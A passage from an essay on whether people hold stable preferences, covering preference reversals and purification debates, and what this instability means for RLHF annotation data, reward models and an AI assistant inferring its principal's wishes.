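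Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the same manipulation had very little effect on valuations of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments in 2014 and found a much smaller effect than the original. A threefold difference in prices is therefore a poor guide to how easily an arbitrary number can change people's valuations. Whatever the size of the effect, a person's answers can be consistent with one another without reflecting a valuation she had beforehand.

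### Finding out by trying

A person's preference might also become apparent only when she experiences what she chose. Simonson, whose experiments on decoys and middle options had helped to establish the constructive account, argued for this view in 2008 in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* He accepts that context often influences answers, but he attributes much of the evidence to people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he also thinks that researchers chose methods likely to produce large effects, and that people have *inherent preferences* that can lie dormant.

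A shopper who can't tell whether she would like a medium-firm pillow may pick it because it is between the soft one and the firm one. After sleeping on it for a week, she will know whether she likes it. Her neck and sleeping habits made that outcome likely before she entered the shop, but no question asked there could have revealed it.

This is a good objection to step 5, but it concerns a different kind of preference from the one in the readout assumption. The shopper was disposed to like some pillows more than others, but she had no ranking she could report, so her answer in the shop was still a product of the options on display.

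*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. It also says that context can affect both how much people expect to enjoy an experience and how much they do enjoy it. If so, even a week with the pillow might not give a measure of preference unaffected by context. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, describe studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

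Experience helps least with the gambles that started the debate. Someone who plays a $-bet once wins or loses, but she can't learn from the result how much a better chance of winning should count against a bigger prize.

### A rational agent inside the erring one

The remaining possibility is that careful reflection would reveal a person's preference. Many economists who accept the evidence of inconsistency treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

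Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell distorts the agent's wishes. They ask why anyone should expect such an agent to exist. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

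Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations, who knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his tastes don't settle how much pleasure a given gain in health is worth, better reasoning won't settle it either. He will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. He could make himself consistent by deciding always to take fruit, but he would then have created the preference, and the cafeteria could learn nothing about Joe from it.

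Kahneman disagreed when Sugden sent him the paper in 2015. In emails that Sugden later published, Kahneman wrote that people often feel that one of their conflicting answers is truer to them than the other. In one of his examples, some people say they would not replace a lost theatre ticket, but would still buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount in cash. Kahneman had noticed informally that people who answered the ticket question first often switched to buying when they reached the cash question. People who answered the cash question first said they would buy in both cases. They seemed to regard the answer about cash as the better one.

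However, people who gave conflicting answers to a problem about lives saved and lives lost were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was right. Kahneman concluded that a person's true self has no answer to some questions. Sugden replied that even when people can say which answer is right, they need a stable judgement about which way of asking is best, and he doubted that people have one as often as Kahneman thought.

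Kahneman's approach offers a practical way to test step 4, by showing a person both of her answers and seeing whether she disowns one. If she does, there is more reason to count the other as her preference. If she stands by both, she has not found a preference by reflecting either.

### The rankings that survive every way of asking

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for ranking options without deciding which answer is the true one. According to *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026), the rule ranks x above y only if the person consistently favours x across conditions, excluding those in which she made an identifiable mistake, such as acting on a false belief. If she favours x in some of the remaining conditions and y in others, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

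The rule is about choices, but it also applies to prices if a higher price counts as favouring a gamble. The woman in the contingent weighting example gives the prize an exponent of 0.7 when choosing and 0.9 when pricing. The table adds a third gamble and shows the sure sum that is as good to her as each gamble with each exponent.

| Gamble | Choosing | Pricing |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet: 94% chance of $3 | $2.75 | $2.80 |
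| $-bet: 50% chance of $6.50 | $2.41 | $3.01 |
| Third bet: 50% chance of $5 | $1.86 | $2.31 |

She ranks the P-bet above the third bet both when she chooses and when she prices, so the rule keeps that ranking. It also keeps her ranking of the $-bet above the third bet, which has the same odds as the $-bet but a smaller prize. She ranks the P-bet above the $-bet when she chooses but below it when she prices, so the rule gives only a *partial ordering*, in which the third bet is last and the other two are unranked relative to each other.

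Being unranked differs from being equally good, because adding ten cents to the $-bet's prize would break a tie but would leave these bets unranked. Her two answers conflict whenever the $-bet's prize is between about $6.05 and $7.39. Below that range she favours the P-bet in both answers, and above it she favours the $-bet in both.

The surviving rankings also depend on which questions the researcher includes. A third way of asking that gave the prize an exponent above 1.24 would put the third bet ahead of the P-bet, so the ranking of the P-bet over the third bet would no longer survive. The ranking of the $-bet over the third bet is safer because it holds for any positive exponent. A researcher who could show that pricing was a mistake would discard the prices and recover a complete order from the choices. Researchers who use the rule therefore still need to judge some answers as errors,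 but they must have a reason before discarding one.

Thoma gives a reason to think that the gaps may be real. She grants that a rational person ought to have complete and consistent preferences. It does not follow that there is one particular set she ought to have, and Thoma calls the assumption that there is the *precision fallacy*. Her example is a choice among three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
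|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who counts advantages will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Her wants may be definite, since she likes every extra square metre and every minute saved, but she has no rate for trading one against the other. Rationality requires her to break the circle but doesn't determine where. Until she breaks it, her wants don't make any of these flats the best for her.

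### Which preferences are left?

Preferences hold up best when one option is better than another in some way and worse in none, provided that people can see this. Students preferred the better wine whatever their social security number, and people wanted more money for a longer noise. In Hsee's dinnerware experiment, however, people who saw only one set valued the smaller one more highly. A researcher can maintain that they prefer more plates only by dismissing their answers as mistakes, which is easy to defend when the larger set contains the smaller. Infante and colleagues accept similar reasoning about household energy, where customers often fail to pick the cheapest of several suppliers of an identical product, but nobody infers that they prefer to pay more.

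Large differences survive too, even between unlike options. Most reversals disappeared when Harrison made the P-bet much better than the $-bet.

Familiarity offers less protection. According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers take a middle position, that consumers construct preferences in areas new to them and settle them with experience. But wine and chocolate were not new to the business students whose prices followed their social security numbers. With experience, people seem to settle how a good compares with others of its kind before they settle what it is worth to them in money.

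The evidence for an existing preference is weakest when people face close trade-offs between unlike attributes. They may rank such options consistently while the question keeps the same form, as many did in repeated choices between gambles and money, but the order often changes when the form does. This does not prove that no preference existed. But the student Lichtenstein interviewed stood by both of his conflicting answers, so if he had a single preference between the two gambles, he could not say what it was.

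## Do the answers used to train AI systems show the same instability?

AI developers depend on people's answers about close trade-offs between unlike attributes, where the evidence that people already have a preference is weakest. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 169,000 pairs of AI responses, each labeled to show which response a human annotator preferred. The annotator has usually never seen either response before, and one may be more accurate while the other is clearer or kinder.

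### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three steps. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones annotators picked tend to score higher. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce responses that score well.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is

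P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose annotators pick A over B 75 per cent of the time. Under the formula, A then scores 1.10 higher than B. If they also pick B over a third response, C, 75 per cent of the time, B scores 1.10 higher than C. A therefore scores 2.20 higher than C, and the formula predicts that annotators will pick A over C 90 per cent of the time.

In training, each label adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the annotator picked. If the model scores A 1.10 higher than B, a label for A adds 0.29 and a label for B adds 1.39. When three in four labels favour A, this gap gives the lowest average penalty.

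The formula allows for random error, so annotators can sometimes pick the response with the lower score. It makes the readout assumption by giving each response only one score, however the developer asks the question and whatever else is on the screen. If people choose A over B when comparing them but rate B higher, no single pair of scores can match both orders.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, they describe *measurement artefacts*, which come from a fault in the task or from careless reading, and *genuine preferences*, which stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. They would discard non-attitudes, repair the task when it produces artefacts, ask more carefully when people are constructing preferences, and train on genuine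 preferences.

They cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments as evidence that people choose one option but rate the other higher, but those experiments compared choices with prices, not ratings. Ratings sometimes agree with choices rather than prices, as they did for delayed payments in the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman. The 1971 experiments therefore don't show whether people's ratings of AI responses conflict with their comparisons.

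### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses from their own conversations. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the response and the AI model were identical.

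They classified 25 of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same AI response, which took no position on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the response seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In one of the artefacts, a person gave a score of 47 to a response that only repeated the prompt, but also scored the same response 1.

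These proportions are weak evidence about what annotators were thinking. The researchers chose between the first two categories largely by content, so a large swing on a greeting counted as a non-attitude and a large swing on a controversial question counted as construction. The 44 cases also include only scores that had already differed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all annotations.

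In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
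| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating a great deal, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. For the reactor, ratings mostly moved one way, and the average fell by 15 points. However, the reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent. One asks how to raise the reactor's activity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise its power output, which some people might reasonably consider milder. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent.

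### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the labels a developer ends up with. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They called the result the *inconsistency ratio*. The more consistent annotators, whose ratios were below the median, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it.

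The researchers next simulated a small annotation project. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 prompts whose label changed when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

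This shows that a harm label can depend heavily on whose ratings a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. The ratio measures variation across different prompts on one theme, not different answers to the same prompt. An annotator who rates a harmless privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 therefore looks less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt 90. Filtering could remove people who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

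### Defending a choice they did not make

In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. On some trials, the experimenters secretly gave them the photograph of the other face instead. People noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

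Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on annotators. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After some comparisons, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

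Wu made the swap after people had chosen, which nobody does in ordinary annotation, so the result does not show that 91 per cent of annotators' labels are unreliable. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts, forget a moment later which was which, and trust what the page shows. Or they can notice the swap and not bother to object. In the questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never reported a swap described the manipulation.

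The justifications suggest that some of the original preferences persisted. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, the person gave reasons that fitted the response she had originally picked, although the screen showed the other one. In 21 per cent, she praised something in the response she had rejected. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to match to either response. AI models classified the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand.

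People will explain even choices they did not make, so an annotator's explanation is poor evidence that she held a preference before she chose. Telling people they made a choice can even create a preference. In a later study that Wu cites, people's false beliefs about which face they had picked influenced their next choices.

The 200 swaps came from only 50 people, so the exact rate is less certain than it would be if each swap came from a different person. The page also hid the other response, which made swaps hard to notice, whereas many annotation platforms show both responses together.

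AI models increasingly judge responses in place of people, so Wu also tested fifteen models. When falsely told that they had picked the other response, nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, but their earlier reasoning was still visible to them. When Wu had the models answer with only a letter and no reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52 per cent of the false statements, up from 1.5 per cent.

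### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. Wu measured the *reward margin*, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in test pairs. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33 per cent.

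Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels reversed and by only 4.5 points with 30 per cent. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. If people pick A over C 90 per cent of the time, A has a lead of 2.20. If one label in six is then reversed at random, A wins only 77 per cent of the recorded comparisons and its lead shrinks to 1.19, but A is still ahead. Random errors mainly make a reward model less confident, and they mostly change the order of close pairs. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model ordered about 20 per cent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

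Errors do more harm when they are concentrated in close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30 per cent of training pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 40 per cent of test pairs. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but an annotator who can't decide will label about half of those pairs correctly by chance, whereas Wu reversed all of their labels.

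Asking people to repeat a comparison is a better test than choice blindness, which cannot be used to estimate how many real labels are wrong because a missed swap leaves the original label unchanged. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to their own past questions to ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better, but these groups are too small to be sure of the difference.

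If each person gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, two of their answers to the same question would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On this rough calculation, which ignores ties, about one label in five goes against the annotator's own usual answer. That is within the range at which Wu's reward margins halved. This estimate comes from only ten people, though, and from pairs the researchers had selected because the responses differed substantially.

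### Rating responses and comparing them

Repeating a question cannot show whether the form of the answer matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether it does. Thirteen people rated individual AI responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and used the ratings to rank the responses.

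| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agree | 40.6% |
| One method gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The two methods give opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers describe this as disagreement in about 60 per cent of cases, but most of it involves ties, which are common on a seven-point scale. Only 14 per cent of the pairs had opposite winners in the two tasks. Even those are not reversals by individuals, because different people did each task. People also often disagreed within one task. A fourth person's answers to the same comparisons matched the verdict of the other three only 63 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

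Ratings and comparisons show no clear sign of differing in a consistent direction, the way choices and prices do. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser responses higher but favour accuracy when they compare. But in one of the paper's detailed examples, people favoured the denser response when comparing and rated it lower.

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, comparisons looked like better training data than ratings only when people also used comparisons to evaluate the results. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses, the rating-trained picks won 39 per cent of the time and the comparison-trained picks won 45 per cent, against 34 per cent for unselected responses. When people rated the responses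 instead, the improvement over unselected responses was about 5 percentage points for the rating-trained picks and about 4 for the comparison-trained picks.

Later work found that irrelevant features influenced AI judges more when they compared responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference changed in about 35 per cent of cases when it compared responses, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also reports that AI judges picked winners between responses whose scores hardly differed, and that many of those verdicts changed when the judges repeated the comparison.

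Comparisons did better in a study of human experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then compare them in pairs two days later. The same five experts rated and compared each painting. All five agreed on 42 per cent of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 29 per cent when the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons. When a pair came up twice, individual experts gave the same answer between 78 and 93 per cent of the time.

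Much of the advantage of comparing answers probably comes from avoiding the rating scale, which people used very differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. But comparing also draws attention to small differences, which helps if they matter, as they may between two paintings, and hurts if one answer only sounds more confident. Greater agreement does not show that either method recovers a preference the experts already had.

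### Adding another response

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of picking A over B depend only on their two scores, so adding a third response should not change those odds. Tripathi and colleagues warn that this may not hold when annotators rank several responses at once. There is little direct evidence about human annotators. The attraction effect was weak or absent when products had pictures or verbal descriptions instead of numbers, so decoys may also have little influence on people reading AI responses.

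*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a test for this instability in an AI model called Jev, which sorted short requests into categories. Adding an unhelpful category changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6 per cent of the requests in one dataset, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it for 15 per cent. These rates roughly doubled or more when the original choice was close. The tasks had correct answers, and Jev's accuracy hardly changed, so the result is at most weak evidence about preferences.

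### When averaging helps

A common reply is that this instability matters little because developers average over many people, so the errors cancel out. Averaging does work well against random error, as the example with one label in six reversed shows. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people judged where advertisements should appear in AI responses. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about .97 out of 1.

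But both halves answered the same question in the same format. If the format pushes everyone's answers in one direction, both halves will shift together and agree closely. In Ariely's auctions, people bid on how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and they came to agree on a price that depended on an arbitrary starting amount. Similarly, in PluriHarms, averaging removed nearly all the effect of wording for the app, but not for the reactor.

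Response length could produce a shared lean of this kind. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that responses one standard deviation longer than average received ratings about 5.6 points higher, a stronger association than for relevance to the prompt. Longer responses may simply contain more useful information, in which case people are right to prefer them. Averaging the ratings would preserve the lean either way. The lean does not appear in every dataset, however. Bansal and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in their human comparisons were equally long.

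Averaging can also mislead when everyone's preferences are perfectly stable but people disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard RLHF combines such people by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks each response by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

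| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The reward model will score B highest, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. The scores therefore show an option-set effect even though every annotator has a fixed ranking and reports it accurately.

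## What should an AI system infer from its principal's answer?

Suppose an AI assistant has to sign one of two supplier contracts for its principal, a woman who runs purchasing for a small company. The steady contract has a 90 per cent chance of saving her $10,000 this year. The long-shot contract has a 20 per cent chance of saving her $60,000. If the contract saves nothing, she pays what she pays now.

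If the assistant asks "Which do you prefer?", she picks the steady contract, and the assistant signs it. If it asks "What is each worth to you?", she says $8,900 for the steady contract and $10,000 for the long shot, so it signs the long shot. The case is invented, but her answers follow the usual pattern for gambles. The contingent weighting model produces them when the exponent on the size of the saving is 0.7 for choosing and 0.9 for pricing. The assistant follows her answer both times, so which contract she gets depends on which question the developer wrote.

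Collecting both answers and fitting one utility function to them doesn't help, because the function can't match both her choice and the order of her prices. In the model, an exponent below 0.84 reproduces the choice and an exponent above 0.84 reproduces the order of the prices. If the assistant weights the two answers equally, it uses 0.8, values the steady contract at about $8,800 and the long shot at about $8,000, and signs the steady one. If it had asked three pricing questions for every choice and weighted all the answers equally, it would use 0.85, value the long shot at about $9,000, and sign the long shot instead. More questions would make the estimate more precise, but the result would still depend on the mix of choice and pricing questions.

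### The case for simply asking

The simplest policy is to ask her which contract she wants and sign that one. AI developers mostly train models on answers from strangers, but an assistant can go back to its principal, tell her what it is about to sign and why, and let her object. She might explain that the $10,000 was a bargaining position, the price she would hold out for if someone wanted to buy the contract from her.

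Most instructions also concern clear differences. With these exponents, her choice and her prices conflict only if the large saving is between about $53,000 and $86,000. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as what AI should satisfy, but they accept that people often know how to weigh one value against another in narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Gregory and colleagues likewise think people can price groceries fairly easily but find it harder to price appliances, cars and homes, which they buy less often.

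When she answers, the woman also authorises the assistant to act. Even if she formed her preference a second earlier, it is her company and her decision. But her permission counts for less if the wording of the request helped to produce it. Slovic describes a similar argument about medicine, made by the philosopher Douglas MacLean in 1991. Many physicians now see themselves as expert advisers who inform patients and leave the decisions to them. MacLean objected that if patients construct their preferences while a physician informs and questions them, the physician is helping to make the decision and can't claim only to advise. He wanted physicians to help consciously and without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple rules for doing so.

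A single mistake in a close case is tolerable. If her choice is the better guide, the long shot is worth about $2,600 less to her than the steady contract, and if her prices are, it is worth about $1,100 more. But the mistakes would not cancel out over many contracts, because pricing favours long shots every time, so an assistant that always asked for prices would gradually leave her with too many of them.

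### Asking in two forms

A cautious assistant could ask for a choice and for prices, and act only when both favour the same option. For a single decision, this amounts to using the partial ordering that holds however the question is asked. The main drawback is that the principal has to answer more questions, and the assistant is sometimes left without an instruction. That could happen often with contracts like these, since participants in the 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman reversed between 40 and 50 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had picked those gambles to produce reversals, and answers about ordinary purchases should conflict much less.

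A choice and a price make a better pair of questions than two requests for a price. "What is each worth to you?" and "What would you pay for each?" both call for answers in dollars, so her answers could agree because both questions draw her attention to the $60,000. The assistant should also leave time between the questions. If it asks both within a minute, she may name prices that fit the choice she has just made, and the assistant will mistake her wish to look consistent for a settled preference.

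When the answers conflict, the assistant can show her both. Kahneman's informal observations suggest that people sometimes disown one of two conflicting answers, and if she does, the assistant can use the other. She might also stand by both, like the student Lichtenstein interviewed. The assistant should then infer that she wants savings and wants them to be reliable, but has no settled rate for trading one against the other. If a contract has to be signed by five o'clock, the assistant needs a default that she agreed to earlier, such as taking the safer contract whenever her answers conflict. She would have to choose that default too, but without a deadline and with several cases in mind.

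### Modelling how she answers

An assistant that knew both of her exponents could predict her choices from her prices, and vice versa. It would then need to ask only one question, provided it knew which kind of answer she wanted it to follow. It can't learn that from her answers alone. The table shows three accounts of the same woman, in which the "true weight" is the exponent that expresses what she really wants.

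| True weight | How her answers mislead | Better contract for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | She gives the size of the saving too much weight when she prices | Steady |
| 0.8 | Too little when she chooses, too much when she prices | Steady |
| 0.9 | Too little when she chooses | Long shot |

All three accounts predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of further choosing and pricing would tell them apart.

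Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. AI researchers often use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra number, β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, from zero (random choice) to infinity (no errors). A separate β for each type of question would allow pricing to be noisier than choosing, but noise alone would not explain why a woman consistently chooses one contract and prices the other higher.

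Researchers could instead build a list of known biases into the model, but it would infer the wrong preferences wherever the list was incomplete. Or they could have the assistant learn a person's biases and preferences together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this fails without further assumptions, even if the assistant favours simpler explanations, because the same behaviour could come from someone pursuing what she wants or someone systematically acting against it.

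Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and effort. An assistant would then treat many biases as shortcuts and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. This assumption rules out the perverse explanations, and it may well help when someone answers in a hurry. It helps less with the contracts, because both answers could come from shortcuts. She may have priced the long shot by starting from $60,000 and not coming down far enough, and she may have chosen the steady contract by looking only at the odds.

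### Helping her work out a view

If she has no settled rate of exchange, the assistant could help her decide on one, as the kind of architect Gregory and colleagues wanted survey designers to be. In their method, people weigh each aspect of a problem separately and score it on a fixed scale. An analyst combines the weights, then changes the scores and weights to see whether the conclusion holds. For pollution in Lake Michigan, one aspect might be the number of dead fish per acre of beach, on a scale from none to the worst plausible number.

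For the contracts, suppose she says that two things matter, the average saving and the chance of saving anything at all, because she has promised her director a saving this year. On a scale from $0 to $15,000, the average savings of $9,000 and $12,000 score 60 and 80. The chances of saving something score 90 and 20. If w is the share of the total weight that she gives to saving something, the totals are

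steady contract: 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

long shot: 20w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 60w.

The totals are equal when w is 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If she isn't sure whether keeping her promise deserves 40 or 60 per cent of the weight, she doesn't need to decide, because the steady contract has the higher total at both. If she wavers between 10 and 30 per cent, she needs to think more about the weight, because the choice depends on it. Working through this may also bring up facts that neither of the original questions covered. For example, if she signs hundreds of contracts a year and nobody minds which of them pay off, she has a good reason to go by the average and take the long shot.

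The analyst also checks the weights against one another. If someone says that an improvement on one scale is worth twice an improvement on a second, and that the second is worth four times an improvement on a third, she should agree that the first is worth eight times the third. If she doesn't, she has to reconsider one of her answers.

There is some evidence that people judge parts better than wholes. Gregory and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Robyn Dawes, who found that simple combinations of people's judgements about parts accurately predicted wholes whose value was known. They also cite encouraging evidence from 1975 that the method reduced disagreement between polarised groups. But as far as they knew, nobody had yet used it to put a dollar value on an environmental resource. Neither finding shows that working through the method would stop a person from reversing her preferences.

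The weights are also answers to questions, and she might have given different weights on a different scale. Gregory and colleagues concede that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited", and rely on other people being able to check the calculation. The process takes time and needs an analyst throughout. An AI assistant could do the analyst's work cheaply, which might make the process worthwhile for a supplier contract, though hardly for an order of printer paper. It would also influence her more than by asking a single question. An assistant that left her promise to the director off the list would have steered her towards the long shot without making any error in the arithmetic.

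### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Developers can get people to answer in the way a preference model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point or two for each move. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and can pick up coins worth a point each. Participants learned the scoring and then compared short stretches of driving, most of them three moves long.

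People could compare two stretches by a score rule or a regret rule. The score rule picks the stretch that has earned more points so far, and the regret rule picks the one that has given up less of the best possible final score. A vehicle that turns away from its destination to collect a coin may do better under the score rule and worse under the regret rule. Many training methods assume that people follow the score rule, but without any intervention, the participants' answers fitted the regret rule better.

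The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in several ways. In one experiment they displayed the relevant number beside each stretch. In another they taught people to calculate it, gave them practice with feedback, and changed the question to match, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" They also gave this training to people who then judged a different game, set in space. Finally, they changed only the wording of the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the intended rule, first in the control group and then with the intervention.

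| Intervention | People per group | Towards the score rule | Towards the regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the wording | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Most of these groups are very small, and the researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. Wording can also have unintended effects. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards the regret rule, although they had written it to encourage a different rule.

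Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing what people want. They could check whether this made the answers more useful because they knew the game's true scoring and could see how well an AI system drove after learning from each group's answers. Most of the interventions helped. But training people on the score rule in the original game made the learned driving worse, even though their answers fitted the rule much better. Those people also had doubts about the rule. They rated how often they agreed that the higher score so far marked the better path, and averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for people trained on the regret rule.

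The trained participants were answering a question about arithmetic rather than saying what they preferred, so the closer fit shows mainly that they had learned to do the sums. That can be harmless or even helpful in a game with a known score, but the contracts have no such score. If the assistant taught its principal that the better contract is always the one with the higher average saving, her answers would fit a model of average savings almost perfectly, and the assistant would learn only the rule it had just taught her. Her company could reasonably train her to follow such a rule as policy, but the assistant should then treat her answers as the company's policy, not as evidence of her own attitude to risk.

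Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of answers, each from a question suited to a different rule. In their lottery example, someone asked to judge results would say winning is better than losing, but asked to judge decisions, she would say it is better not to buy a ticket. These answers don't contradict each other, and a system could learn from both if it had the question that prompted each. Separate sets would not resolve a conflict between someone's choice of contract and the prices she puts on the contracts, because both are supposed to measure the same thing. But the lottery example is still a good reason to record the question along with the answer.

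### Letting a language model answer for her

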